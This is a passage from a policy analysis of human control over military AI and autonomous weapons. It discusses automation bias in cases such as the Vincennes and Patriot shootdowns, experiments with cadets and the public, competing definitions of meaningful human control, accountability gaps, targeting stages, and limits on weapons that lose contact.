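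Nadibaidze (2025), in *Governing AI Technologies in Military Systems from the Bottom Up*, draws on this research and defines human agency as the ability to understand a system and foresee its effects, deliberate in time, and act in a way that changes how the system is used. By this definition, the Patriot crew lost agency because it had little means of working out that it should refuse to fire, even though it could have refused.

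The argument rests mainly on studies of particular systems and accidents, which can exaggerate the problem because successful interceptions and wrong labels that operators correct rarely lead to an inquiry. The accidents do show that experienced organisations can keep a person in the loop and still get very little judgement from that person.

### Why famous rescues mislead

Cases in which officers correctly dismissed a false alarm, by contrast, make human judgment look better than the evidence supports. Every warning of a mass nuclear attack so far has been false, so an officer who dismissed them all without checking would have been right every time. The record therefore shows that some people are willing to disbelieve an alarm, but not whether they can tell a false alarm from a real attack.

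The known cases are also a biased sample. If someone had believed a false alarm and started a nuclear war, there might be no survivors to record it. Governments also keep embarrassing incidents secret, and the Petrov incident became public only in the early 1990s. Stories with a hero are more likely to circulate than routine false alarms. In 1979 and 1980, American command centres held more than 3,000 conferences to assess possible missile launches, and nearly all ended quickly.

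One of the better-documented incidents makes human judgement look less impressive, because the officers involved had other data to check the warning against. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs the night of 3 June 1980 from declassified papers. At about 2.25 a.m., a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled American bombers, showed two missiles coming from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. Officers there also had direct data from satellites and radars, which showed no attack. By one account, they phoned the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which received data from all the sensors, and were told it had detected nothing.

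They nevertheless sent bomber crews to their aircraft and told them to start the engines. The crews shut the engines off within minutes, but false numbers kept appearing at other command centres. By about 2.40 everyone reportedly agreed that the data were wrong. Ten minutes later, the duty officer at the Pentagon called a higher-level conference anyway, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. The alert lasted 33 minutes.

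The cause was a faulty 47-cent computer chip. Three days later the chip produced another false warning of an attack, and Strategic Air Command sent the crews to start their engines again, although it already knew about the fault.

Nobody launched a weapon, so in one sense the people did their job, but they took a long time to act on what they already knew. The reconstruction attributes the delay to checklists that had no entry for distrust of the system, and to an assumption that the Soviet Union might attack at any minute. It concludes that keeping a human in the loop guarantees nothing by itself.

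In another American false alarm, the one caused by training tapes, national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski believed the warning. Robert Gates describes it in a memoir excerpted by the National Security Archive. Brzezinski heard by phone at night that 2,200 Soviet missiles were on their way, and he was convinced that the United States had to hit back. A minute before he meant to call the president, his assistant rang again to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. Brzezinski had not noticed the error himself, and he was lucky that a separate source of data existed and that somebody checked it in time.

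### Trusting too much and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. It leads to *errors of commission*, in which people act on a wrong recommendation, as the Patriot crews did, and *errors of omission*, in which they fail to act because the system gave no alert. The opposite is *algorithm aversion*, in which people reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is more reliable than their own judgement.

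Reliable systems can make automation bias worse. In a review, Lyell and Coiera found that people made more automation bias errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. A reviewer who has seen a system identify 500 contacts correctly has little reason to inspect the next one closely. If the software improves, the reviewer may therefore catch a smaller share of its remaining errors.

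The two biases are easy to confuse in real cases. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the Vincennes as an example of algorithm aversion, on the view that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected the identification. The official investigation does not support that description. Aegis was not designed to identify types of aircraft. It supplied accurate heights, speeds and codes, which the crew misread or attached to the wrong aircraft. Carlson's silence on the Sides looks more like excessive trust, although he could not see the system he was relying on.

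Experiments can separate the two biases because the researcher knows when the machine is wrong. Horowitz and Kahn ran one of the largest, with about 9,000 adults in nine countries: the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France, Sweden, Japan, South Korea and Australia. The samples represented the adult population, except in Russia and China, where they covered only urban adults.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's armed forces or to an adversary. They learned to identify aircraft by features such as wing and tail shape, and practised five times with feedback. They then judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. After most answers they received a recommendation from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was right and whether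 it had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still in testing.

The main outcome was how often people switched their answers after AI advice. People who knew very little about AI switched fairly rarely. Those who knew a little more switched most often, and those who knew the most switched least, or close to it. The table gives Horowitz and Kahn's estimated probabilities of switching, with other characteristics held at their averages.

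| Measure of AI background | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiarity (having heard or read about AI) | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge (two quiz questions) | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience (coding and use of AI applications) | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn compare this curve to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overestimate how much they understand. The curve mostly shows how willing people were to rely on AI, and is weaker evidence of how often AI misled them. Switching answers is not the same as automation bias, because the advice was often right and a person who switches to a right answer has used the machine well.

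The differences are also modest, and few participants were near the expert end, with only 25 answering both quiz questions correctly. These results are a poor basis for deciding how much an armed force's operators should know about AI, but they suggest that a short introductory course could increase reliance on AI before it improves judgement.

### What cadets did differently

The participants in that study were members of the public, sitting at home with nothing at stake. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They describe the result as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

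In the easier rounds, where people could see enough to check the advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice less than half as often as the public did (3.9% of cases against 9%). These percentages seem to cover all rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. In the rounds where it was wrong, the chance of following it, as estimated with the paper's statistical model, was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

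Cadets also paid more attention than the matched public to whether the adviser had been properly tested. They switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. In a separate set of questions, cadets were more excited about AI than the public, more worried about its dangers, and less inclined to think it more accurate than people.

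The paper's conclusion that undue distrust was much more common than undue trust looks less secure. It rests on the finding that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of cases, but the paper counts anyone who kept their first answer after correct advice as having rejected it. Kahn and colleagues say that they kept only rounds in which the AI contradicted the first answer, but the totals suggest that they kept nearly all rounds with AI advice. If 236 cadets played five easier rounds each and got AI advice in 44% of them, there were about 519 rounds with advice, and the analysis includes 516. The 45% therefore probably includes many people whose first answer was already right, and real distrust of the AI was presumably much rarer.

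The reason the cadets did better is also uncertain. The paper suggests that military education and exposure to AI helped. But in the model that compared cadets with the public, AI background made no significant difference, and neither did practice scores, age or sex. The two groups also took the survey three years apart, and chatbots became common in between. The cadets may also be more careful, or more used to taking tests about aircraft.

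The experiment probably understates how much a machine can sway people, because participants gave an independent answer first. A real operator often sees the software's label before forming any opinion, as the Patriot crews did. The participants also had no ship to defend and no reason to think a wrong answer would kill anyone. The error rates are therefore a poor guide to how many mistakes a supervisor would catch in a crisis.

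### Which remedies work

Training is the most popular remedy, but the evidence for it is indirect. Kahn and colleagues did not train some cadets and leave others untrained, so their study cannot isolate the effect of training. In the larger survey, people with perfect practice scores switched their answers after AI advice about 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for people who got every practice round wrong. This suggests that operators should learn to do the task without the machine, as well as learn about the machine. However, the finding is only a correlation, and people who are good at a task need less advice.

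The content of training probably matters as much as the amount. After the Vincennes disaster, US Department of Defense investigators proposed missile exercises in which some target drones would fly like airliners and transmit civilian codes, so that crews would practise holding fire as well as firing. The Patriot accidents 15 years later suggest that the armed forces had not fully absorbed the idea.

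The same investigators recommended adding an option to show altitude directly on the large Aegis screen and a way to make the code reader follow the selected aircraft. Both changes address specific mistakes the crew made. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs added that the screen should show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. These changes are sensible, but a better screen might not have changed the minds of people who were convinced they were under attack.

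Experiments in other fields give some guidance on interface design. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with a recommendation and verify it independently. Explanations can backfire when they are too simple or too demanding, especially for people who know little about AI. An explanation may also make a wrong answer more convincing. Independent verification requires a separate source of information, such as the sensors that ended Brzezinski's false alarm. No interface can provide an independent check if the operator's only information comes from the software under review.

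Showing people how uncertain a system is seems to help somewhat. In the nine-country survey, describing the AI as well tested rather than still in testing raised switching by only 1.7 percentage points. The cadets reacted more strongly. But these descriptions covered the AI in general and did not give its confidence in identifying a particular aircraft. On the Vincennes, the announcement of an F-14 was based on one or two momentary readings of a code. A warning about this might have made the crew more careful, but the aircraft experiments did not test that kind of warning.

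They did not test an imposed delay either. The closest they came was the harder rounds, which gave people less time and also hid more of the aircraft. People switched about 3.5 percentage points more often after AI advice in those rounds, but because both conditions changed together, nobody can say how much of the increase came from haste.

History suggests that delay helps only if people can learn something new while they wait. While Brzezinski waited, readings arrived from a second set of sensors. Rogers also waited, letting the aircraft come well within 15 nautical miles before he fired, and the investigators praised him for it. But in that extra time he received the false reports that the aircraft was descending. The delay would have helped him more if Carlson had used it to say what he thought.

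Nadibaidze collected further suggestions from 47 experts, including interfaces that show clearly when a system is not working as planned and a "trust but verify" approach to its output. Most of these suggestions still need to be tested under realistic pressure.

### AI as an adviser to leaders

So far, machines have raised alarms, and people have had to decide whether to believe them. Some researchers think AI could instead help leaders understand an adversary. Erskine's *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* gathers the findings of an Australian National University project that ran from 2022 to 2025. Its most optimistic contribution is by Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes.

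Wheeler and Holmes start from the *security dilemma*, in which one state arms or mobilises out of fear and its rival mistakes this for aggression. Leaders show "security dilemma sensibility" when they accept that the other side may be acting out of fear, and that their own actions may have helped cause that fear. Kennedy and his advisers eventually did so during the Cuban missile crisis, but frightened and exhausted leaders find it difficult.

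Wheeler and Holmes see AI's lack of such emotions as a possible advantage. Software could search historical records and current intelligence for patterns that analysts overlook, and suggest less hostile explanations for an opponent's behaviour. They explore the idea in thought experiments on the Cuban crisis and on Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983 that some Soviet officials may have believed was cover for a real attack. But they do not want AI to take over, because it cannot build trust between leaders as personal meetings can, and they fear that reliance on data would make diplomacy impersonal.

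The proposal addresses a real weakness. The crew of the Vincennes needed somebody to insist on another explanation for the blip, and the one officer who suggested an airliner had no effect. A program that always listed the peaceful explanations might have been harder to ignore, though the crew might also have stopped reading its messages. Such a list would be more useful in a political crisis, when there are hours or days to think, than to a captain with under four minutes.

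A thought experiment about a famous crisis is weak evidence because everybody now knows how the crisis ended. Modern AI models are trained on accounts of the Cuban missile crisis, so their answers may reflect the work of later historians more than any insight into Khrushchev. A leader would also have trouble checking a model's assessment that an adversary is afraid, because radar cannot confirm it. If the assessment is wrong, the leader could ignore preparations for a real attack.

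Other contributors to the project are more worried than Wheeler and Holmes, although they do not reply to them point by point. Luba Zatsepina argues that competition over AI in nuclear command could become an arms race and make nuclear decisions harder to predict. She accepts that AI can support these decisions but wants people to remain central to them. Her concern applies even to AI that gives good advice, since a government may adopt it early for fear that a rival will do so first.

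Zena Assaad and Elizabeth Williams stress that AI makes decision-support systems more complex, so operators lose some of their basic knowledge of how the systems work. They also point out that people design and train these systems and set their limits. A system without emotions can therefore still reflect its makers' assumptions. If they assume that the adversary is aggressive, the software's advice may repeat that assumption while appearing neutral.

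Benjamin Zala would limit what governments do with warnings that AI helps to produce. He sees promising uses in planning evasive manoeuvres and verifying arms control agreements. AI could also detect unusual activity around a country's nuclear forces and so make its government more confident that they would survive an attack. The danger is greater when leaders use the same kind of analysis to decide whether an attack has begun, because launching a submarine's missiles in response to a false alarm does far more harm than moving the submarine.

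Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) argues that AI in early warning could greatly reduce the risk of inadvertent escalation if it gave leaders more time to decide. That depends on whether they spend the extra minutes checking the warning or preparing a response, and in June 1980 American officers did both in the half hour they had.

Ashley Deeks, a legal scholar, thinks that adversaries may forgive a human error more readily than a machine error, and recommends that states hesitate to replace people with systems that are no more accurate than the people they replace. If she is right, a leader who acts on bad advice from software may find it harder to persuade the other side that it was an honest mistake. Her standard is also difficult to apply to nuclear crises, because there have been too few to measure how accurate people are in them.

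## What meaningful human control requires

The crews of the Vincennes and the Patriot batteries were in the loop, so a rule requiring only that a person be in the loop would not have prevented any of those deaths. "Meaningful human control" is an attempt to specify what else that person needs. Campaigners, lawyers and philosophers have argued about it since 2013, and their answers would lead to quite different conclusions about Astria's patrol boats.

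### The first version

In March 2013 a British defence minister promised Parliament that weapons would "always be under human control". His ministry's doctrine was less clear. In a 2011 note, the ministry had described an uncrewed aircraft that searches an area and reports possible targets to a supervisor. It wrote that letting the aircraft fire by itself would be "only a small technical step" and would be legal if the software properly assessed the legal principles.

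The British campaign group Article 36, in *Killer Robots* (2013), replied that a person always sets some parameters for a weapon's mission, so "human control" has to mean more than that. It called for "meaningful human control" over each individual attack, with at least three elements:

- Information: the operator and the planners know enough about the target area, the reason the system suggested a particular object, the aims of the mission, and the attack's immediate and longer-term effects.
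- Action: a person takes a positive step to start the attack.
- Accountability: the people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the outcome.

A single attack may hit several objects, but on this view control stops being meaningful if the weapon makes further attacks that each need separate thought.

### Three later accounts

In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, written for diplomats in Geneva, Roff and Moyes (2016) call for predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user; timely human action with a chance to intervene; and accountability. They also require a person to activate the weapon while the information behind the decision is still current.

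One account of meaningful human control places it at the tactical level, the lowest level at which someone has to make a legal judgement, so an admiral's general orders are not enough. It also bars a weapon from moving from one attack to the next unless a person orders it to.

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, start from weapons that armed forces already use. A fighter pilot who shoots at an aircraft beyond visual range may have only seconds to decide and relies entirely on sensors and computers, but Horowitz and Scharre still consider the pilot in control. At least 30 countries have defences that shoot down incoming missiles or aircraft under human supervision, without anyone approving each shot. Horowitz and Scharre derive three components of meaningful human control from such cases. First, the operator makes an informed, conscious decision. Second,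 the operator has enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the action is lawful. Third, the armed forces have designed and tested the weapon, and trained its operators, so that the operators can control it effectively.

They reject a stricter proposal from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control that would require commanders to have "full contextual and situational awareness" and a way to call off the attack quickly. A catapult crew lacked that awareness and could not stop a rock after launching it.

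This method assumes that current practice is good enough. Horowitz and Scharre write that supervised defences have raised few questions in decades of use, but they also cite the Patriot shootdowns as a real case of missing accountability. Bode (2025) argues in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* that such practice has gradually lowered the standard of human control, and that states have come to accept the weak position of air-defence operators without deciding to. She sees the same pattern in loitering munitions, which circle over an area before diving at a target. The anti-personnel models she examined can stay in the air for 15 minutes to six hours, and the person launching one may not know exactly what it will hit.

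CNAS (2015), which had published Horowitz and Scharre's paper, told states that these ideas helped explain control over existing, non-autonomous weapons, but it took no position on whether the CCW should adopt the concept.

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) base their account on theories of free will and moral responsibility. They set two necessary conditions for such control, *tracking* and *tracing*.

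Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. One illustration is software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did very well, but only because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background. It would have labeled a husky in snow as a wolf. Tracking therefore depends on what a system would do if the facts were different. Astria's boat tracks the relevant fact if, across a wide range of conditions, it would detect an attack if and only if the frigate was attacking. It must then also act as the relevant people would have reason to want.

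Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system properly understands what it can do and what is morally at stake, so that responsibility for the outcome leads back to that person. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but is responsible for choosing to drink before driving. An officer who sends out a boat that nobody can stop may likewise be responsible for choosing to send it.

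The table shows what Astria would have to do under each account before its boats could fire on a ship.

| Account | What Astria would have to do |
| --- | --- |
| Article 36 | Have a person start each attack, knowing which ship it is and why the software selected it |
| Roff and Moyes | Have an officer at the tactical level judge each attack, and make the boat wait for a new order before the next one |
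| Horowitz and Scharre | Test the boat, train the officer who sends it out, and give that officer enough information to judge whether its attacks will be lawful |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Show that the boat would hold fire whenever the relevant people had reason to, for instance if the frigate visibly stood down, and make sure someone understands the boat well enough to answer for it |

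The boat that killed four sailors fails the first two tests because nobody ordered that attack. It could pass Horowitz and Scharre's test if a well-informed officer had sent it out under tight limits. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think autonomous weapons in general are likely to fail the tracking condition, because they cannot follow the reasoning the law requires or adapt to everything that matters morally in their surroundings.

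All four accounts concentrate on the law and ethics of killing, but an officer could fully control a lawful strike on a warship and still start a war that the officer's own government did not want. In a crisis, knowing the situation also has to include some idea of how the other government will interpret the attack.

### Who answers for a mistake

Suppose the boat fired because of a software fault. The officer who sent it out did not choose the frigate as a target and may have had no reason to expect the attack. The programmers did not intend it either. A court cannot try the boat, and it might not convict any person, because serious criminal charges usually require proof of knowledge or intention. No one might be convicted even though people designed, tested, bought and launched the weapon. This is called the *accountability gap* or responsibility gap. Supporters of meaningful human control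 want to close it by ensuring that, before any attack, some person knows enough and can do enough to deserve blame if it goes wrong.

Governments cannot close the responsibility gap just by appointing someone to take the blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that blaming a person who lacked real control would be unfair and hard for courts to enforce. The Patriot operators came close to lacking that control.

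Roff and Moyes think much of the problem comes from treating weapons as agents. If lawyers treat them as tools, the existing rules on commanders' responsibility apply, and states could extend those rules to cover recklessness or dereliction of duty. Roff has compared advanced autonomous weapons to the marine mammals that navies use to locate mines. The animal acts by itself, but a handler who fails to train or care for it properly can still be guilty of neglect.

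Lena Trabucco, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, objects that accountability is not really part of control, because it comes after the attack and does not change how the weapon behaves. But accountability can affect what people do before the attack, since an officer who expects an inquiry has a reason to ask what the boat will do if the frigate turns towards it.

### Five working conditions

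These accounts overlap enough to produce a short list that a commander could check:

1. Knowledge of the system. The person knows what the weapon treats as a target, how it tends to fail, and which conditions nobody has tested it in.
2. Knowledge of the situation. The person knows what is in the area, what the attack is for and, in a crisis, how the adversary is likely to see it.
3. Time. The person can use this knowledge before the decision becomes irreversible.
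4. Power to intervene. The person can refuse, stop the weapon, or limit in advance where, when and at what it may fire.
5. Responsibility. The person knows that the decision is theirs and that they will have to answer for it.

*A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Kwik, 2022) combines earlier proposals into a similar framework. Its main elements are awareness, the choice of weapon, control over the context, predictability and accountability. Awareness helps people choose a suitable weapon and limit where they use it. Awareness and those limits let them predict what the weapon will do, and all of this makes it fair to hold them responsible. Time is not a separate element, which matters more when a captain has three minutes to decide than in a planned attack.

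Meeting one condition does little good if another fails badly. A stop button is useless to someone who cannot tell when to press it. In June 1980, American officers had time and good data but were slow to act on them. However, some conditions can partly make up for others. If a commander has confined a weapon to a small, empty area for ten minutes, people have less need to intervene during that time.

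### Pressing the button, and not pressing it

A person can approve every shot without having real control. Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) describes the simplest case, in which someone presses a "fire" button whenever a light comes on and has no other information.

A more realistic case would be an operator on shore who supervises six of Astria's boats. One boat reports a hostile vessel with 95% confidence, and she has eight seconds to answer. Her screen shows an icon but no camera picture. She doesn't know how the software arrived at 95%, or that the frigate has been sitting in the same place for a week. She approves, as she has in every exercise. She lacks time and knowledge of both the system and the situation, so although she can refuse, she has no basis for doing so. She is still responsible for the decision, though it would be hard to call that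 fair. Trabucco adds that an operator might respond differently if the screen emphasised the 5% chance that the target was not an enemy, in which case whoever designed the screen has partly made the decision.

A person can also control a weapon without approving each shot. For example, a ship's captain may have an automatic gun that shoots down missiles. She has trained with it and knows what it misidentifies as a missile. She checks that no friendly or civilian aircraft are nearby, switches the gun on because an attack seems likely, watches it, and switches it off when the danger has passed. She doesn't decide whether to fire at any particular missile, but she meets all five conditions, mostly through what she does before the first shot.

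Article 36 discusses a harder case, an artillery shell that searches a defined area for the heat of a combat vehicle's engine and strikes the first match. The commander chooses the area shortly before launch but not the exact target. This can work if the area is small, the time is short and the commander knows what is there. If the commander doesn't know, the shell may hit a tractor, a lorry or a school bus, since those have warm engines too.

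### Is the term too vague?

The most common complaint about meaningful human control is that nobody knows what it means. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), points out that people do not even agree on whether humans should control the weapon, its critical functions (selecting and attacking targets) or individual attacks. For example, a navy could have enough control over its boats to ensure that they always return, but little control over whom they shoot.

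Masoud Zamani's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* (Lieber Institute, 2025) finds that the original 2013 paper uses "meaningful human control" ambiguously. In one place it is something governments should ensure, and in another it helps define the weapons they should not develop. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (Human Rights Watch and IHRC, 2016) uses the phrase in the second way, describing fully autonomous weapons as those that would select and engage targets without meaningful human control. Under that definition, a weapon with meaningful human control is not fully autonomous, so the debate over what to ban depends on what counts as "meaningful".

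Article 36 (2016) replied that it had always offered the phrase to structure the debate, not to conclude it. Roff and Moyes likewise say that "meaningful" marks a gap for negotiators to fill. They have a point, because the law of armed conflict already relies on inexact standards. Commanders must judge, without a formula, whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. But that rule has a long history of military manuals, training and legal argument behind it, and meaningful human control has much less.

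The vagueness may also have helped the term spread. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, call human control a watchword that has gained support across the range of opinion. People can agree on a watchword more easily than on whether Astria's boats meet the requirement. The alternative wording in recent UN drafts, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", leaves just as much open.

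### Control before the last click

Another criticism is that the debate focuses too much on the last person to touch the controls. Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar, argued in 2019 that people exercise control throughout the planning of an attack, so looking only at the operator misses much of it. For example, a pilot who bombs a fixed target may be carrying out a choice that commanders, lawyers and staff made together before take-off.

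Trabucco imagines a drone that finds an enemy vehicle 15 seconds before it will enter a residential area. The drone requests permission to strike. The operator is still thinking when three seconds remain, and with one second left the drone fires anyway, killing six noncombatants. The public asks whether the operator had meaningful control. Trabucco thinks they should also ask about the designers, and about the planner who sent the drone there and authorised it to strike in remote areas.

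In Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, Trabucco describes human control as a series of judgements built into a weapon throughout its life. Designers choose the training data and what the operator will see. Commanders decide whether to use the weapon and set limits on area, time and targets. Operators guide and watch the weapon and break off attacks, but in some ways they have the least control of the three.

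This correction is useful, but it applies more to the public debate than to the written proposals. Article 36 included attack planners from the start, and Roff and Moyes cover design, training and what happens after an attack. But they do not let good planning replace a judgement about the particular attack. That restriction especially matters in a crisis, because a designer's judgement about what counts as an attack may be several years old, and a planner's may predate that morning's ceasefire talks. Spreading control across many people can also bring back the accountability gap, since each can say that someone else made the important decision.

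Trabucco also objects to requiring a person to start each attack, because this gives up the speed that makes autonomous weapons attractive. Losing that speed is a real disadvantage in a battle, but when both governments hope to end a confrontation peacefully, they may want to slow down attacks on crewed ships.

### Too strict or too loose

Wood (2026) argues in *Ethics and Information Technology* that some versions of the standard are in effect a ban. If a person must directly control every individual attack, armed forces would have to give up the automatic defences that protect ships and vehicles from missiles. Even a simple weapon that scatters explosives over an area might not meet the standard, since nobody decides where each piece lands.

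Wood thinks people can control a weapon they cannot supervise or recall, provided they set suitable limits beforehand. His example is an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. A commander can keep it away from building sites and farmland, or use it at night when farmers are unlikely to be working. In his view, people must set the rules that the weapon follows, but they need not take part in each firing. He calls such weapons "will-extending" because they carry out a person's choice.

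He contrasts them with "will-offloading" systems, which lead people to hand over the choice itself. His main example is AI decision-support systems. An analyst who approves every target the software recommends may have less control than an officer who sends out an autonomous weapon after thinking carefully about where it will go. This fits the evidence on automation bias, but the difference depends more on how people use a system than on its type. An officer can also launch an autonomous weapon with whatever settings the software suggests, and Wood accepts that well-designed decision support can improve a person's judgement.

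Wood is a little unfair to Article 36, which had already discussed limits on area and time as a form of control in 2013. His objection to the tracking condition is also weaker than it looks, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the human operators as part of the system. Wood points out that a thermostat is under his control even though it cannot detect that a sick colleague is coming to visit and needs a warmer room. But a thermostat together with an owner who remembers the visit can respond to the colleague's illness.

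Wood's own standard may be too loose. He says that a person who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control of the gun but is using it with gross negligence. If that counts, a government could meet the standard while behaving recklessly, and other laws would have to stop it. Wood does add safeguards. Users must be competent and should limit the weapon to a small area and a short period, and the weapon must not keep learning in the field. But he also assumes that states act in good faith, which Astria and Belmar doubt of each other.

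Much of this dispute depends on what counts as one "attack". If each missile is an attack, a requirement to approve every attack rules out nearly all automatic defence. But a single approval on Monday would cover anything the boats do on Friday if a week of patrols around the shoal counts as one attack. The law does not set a precise boundary. Roff and Moyes worry that autonomous weapons will lead to a broader definition, until people judge almost no individual use of force. In a crisis, this seems more dangerous than defining an attack too narrowly. A workable compromise would let one decision cover several incoming missiles within a few minutes, but require a new decision before firing on a different ship.

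### "Mindful" control

In *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, Holland Michel (2026) proposes replacing "meaningful" with "mindful" because he thinks the current term is too passive and too vague. An armed force could install a stop button, name a responsible officer and complete every checklist without the officer ever thinking about the attack. Mindful control would require the user to be present, conscious and undistracted, and to notice when tiredness, stress or bias is affecting their judgement. He suggests that the weapon's interface could make users check other sources for signs of nearby civilians before they approve an attack.

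Mindfulness concerns whether people use the knowledge and time they have, which the five conditions leave out. The crew of the Vincennes might have done better if someone had noticed that fear of an attack was shaping what they saw. But paying attention would not have given Astria's operator a camera picture or more than eight seconds. Holland Michel calls mindfulness measurable, but an inspector can check for a stop button much more easily than for an officer's concentration. He concedes that it may be too late to replace the term "meaningful", and proposes using mindfulness to judge whether control is meaningful, for instance when investigators ask whether a user uncritically trusted or dismissed the AI.

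He also writes that nobody can rush a mindful act. Applying that to each shot would rule out a ship's missile defences, so the captain would instead have to think carefully before switching them on.

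## Where people decide before and during an attack

When a captain switches on her ship's missile defences, she makes one decision in a long series that begins with ministers and ends with the analysts who work out what the weapon hit.

### From authorisation to assessment

Suppose that, some weeks after the shooting at the shoal, Astria considers a missile strike on a coastal radar station in Belmar. The table divides that strike into nine stages. Armed forces divide the process differently, and in practice the stages overlap.

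| Stage | Who decides | What they know | What they can no longer change afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Political authorisation | Head of government and ministers | The aims of the strike and the state of diplomacy, but little about the target | Belmar's reaction, if it notices the preparations |
| Rules of engagement | Defence ministry and senior commanders | The kinds of situation they expect | The orders of any unit that has lost contact, which will follow the last version it received |
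| Target development | Intelligence analysts | What the station is and what stands around it, as of the latest pictures | Nothing yet, but later stages tend to inherit any error |
| Legal review | The commander, on a military lawyer's advice | What the analysts put in the file | Nothing yet, though few people will want to reopen the question |
| Weapon choice | Planners and the commander | Range, accuracy, blast and flight time | After launch, how long the strike takes and whether anyone can call it off |
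| Activation | The officer who orders the launch | The latest picture of the target, which may be hours old | The launch, which Belmar may detect; if the weapon has no data link, everything that follows too |
| Supervision | The operator | What the weapon's sensors and data link show | Any engagement the operator lets pass |
| Stopping | The operator or commander | The same, plus any news from above, such as a ceasefire | The strike itself, after the last point at which the weapon can break off |
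| Assessment | Analysts, commanders and finally political leaders | Pictures of the damage, often incomplete | The harm; they can still decide whether to strike again and what to tell Belmar |

Decisions start with the people who know most about the politics and end with the people who can see the target. Astria's lawyers ask whether the strike is lawful, and its planners ask whether it will destroy the radar. After the first stage, it may be nobody's job to ask whether Belmar will take the loss of its coastal radar as the start of an invasion. If the diplomatic situation changes in the meantime, somebody has to tell the officer who can still stop the missile.

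The time people have to decide depends mostly on the target. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes how the United States handles "deliberate" targets, which it selects in advance. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, keeps a target list that the military has built up over decades, and military lawyers scrutinise it. Reviewers recheck each target 24 to 48 hours before a strike. When the target is a missile launcher on the back of a lorry, the same stages may have to fit into a few minutes.

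Software has started to merge the stages. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the Pentagon's main targeting platform, which Palantir built. Image-recognition models find possible targets in live drone or satellite video and mark them with a yellow box. A user selects one, and the software proposes and ranks the aircraft or other forces that could strike it, comparing distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can then order the strike and watch the result on the same screen. The Pentagon's chief AI officer said in March 2026 that this used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections from one to the next by hand.

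The transfers were slow, and few people will miss them, but each one probably also brought in somebody new who might have noticed a mistake. An armed force that removes them should decide where else a second person will look at the target.

Assessment is the stage that armed forces can most easily neglect, because the attack is over, but it can still prevent future mistakes. The experts surveyed for Nadibaidze's *Map of Practices* (2025) wanted users to report back to developers after a system enters service, and armed forces to revise or retire systems that perform badly.

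### Limits for a weapon out of contact

People need a working link to a weapon to supervise or stop it. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, points out that once jamming cuts a drone off, only what people entered before launch still matters when courts decide who is liable. Those inputs are also the only control people still have over the drone. Suppose that one of Astria's patrol boats carries four missiles, can travel at 30 knots, and has just lost its radio link. Its commander can no longer control the boat, but may have set five kinds of limit before it left.

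A limit on target types might allow the boat to fire only at uncrewed boats. The limit is meant to contain the software's mistakes, but it protects sailors only as long as the same software can tell crewed vessels from uncrewed ones. If low sun makes the boat classify a frigate as a drone, the limit will not prevent an attack on the frigate.

A limit on area depends less on the targeting software. A boat that stays out for six hours could otherwise be anywhere within 180 nautical miles, but a limit might keep it in a box five miles across, which officers can check for fishing boats before they send it. They also have to check the water around the box, because a missile can fly out of the box. The limit depends on navigation, so an adversary who feeds the boat false satellite positions can move the box without anyone in Astria knowing.

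The third limit, on duration, needs only a clock, which is hard to spoof. It limits how old the commander's decision can be when the boat fires. If the boat leaves at eleven with permission to fire for two hours, and the governments agree a ceasefire at noon, the boat could still fire during the first hour of the ceasefire. With a week's permission, it could still fire for almost a week. A shorter patrol also means fewer encounters, and so fewer chances for error.

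Limiting the number of engagements does the most to contain a fault that many boats share. If 20 boats with four missiles each all make the same mistake, they can fire 80 missiles, or 20 if each boat must stop after one. Twenty would still be a disaster, but a captain who sees one shot and then no more has better reason to suspect a malfunction.

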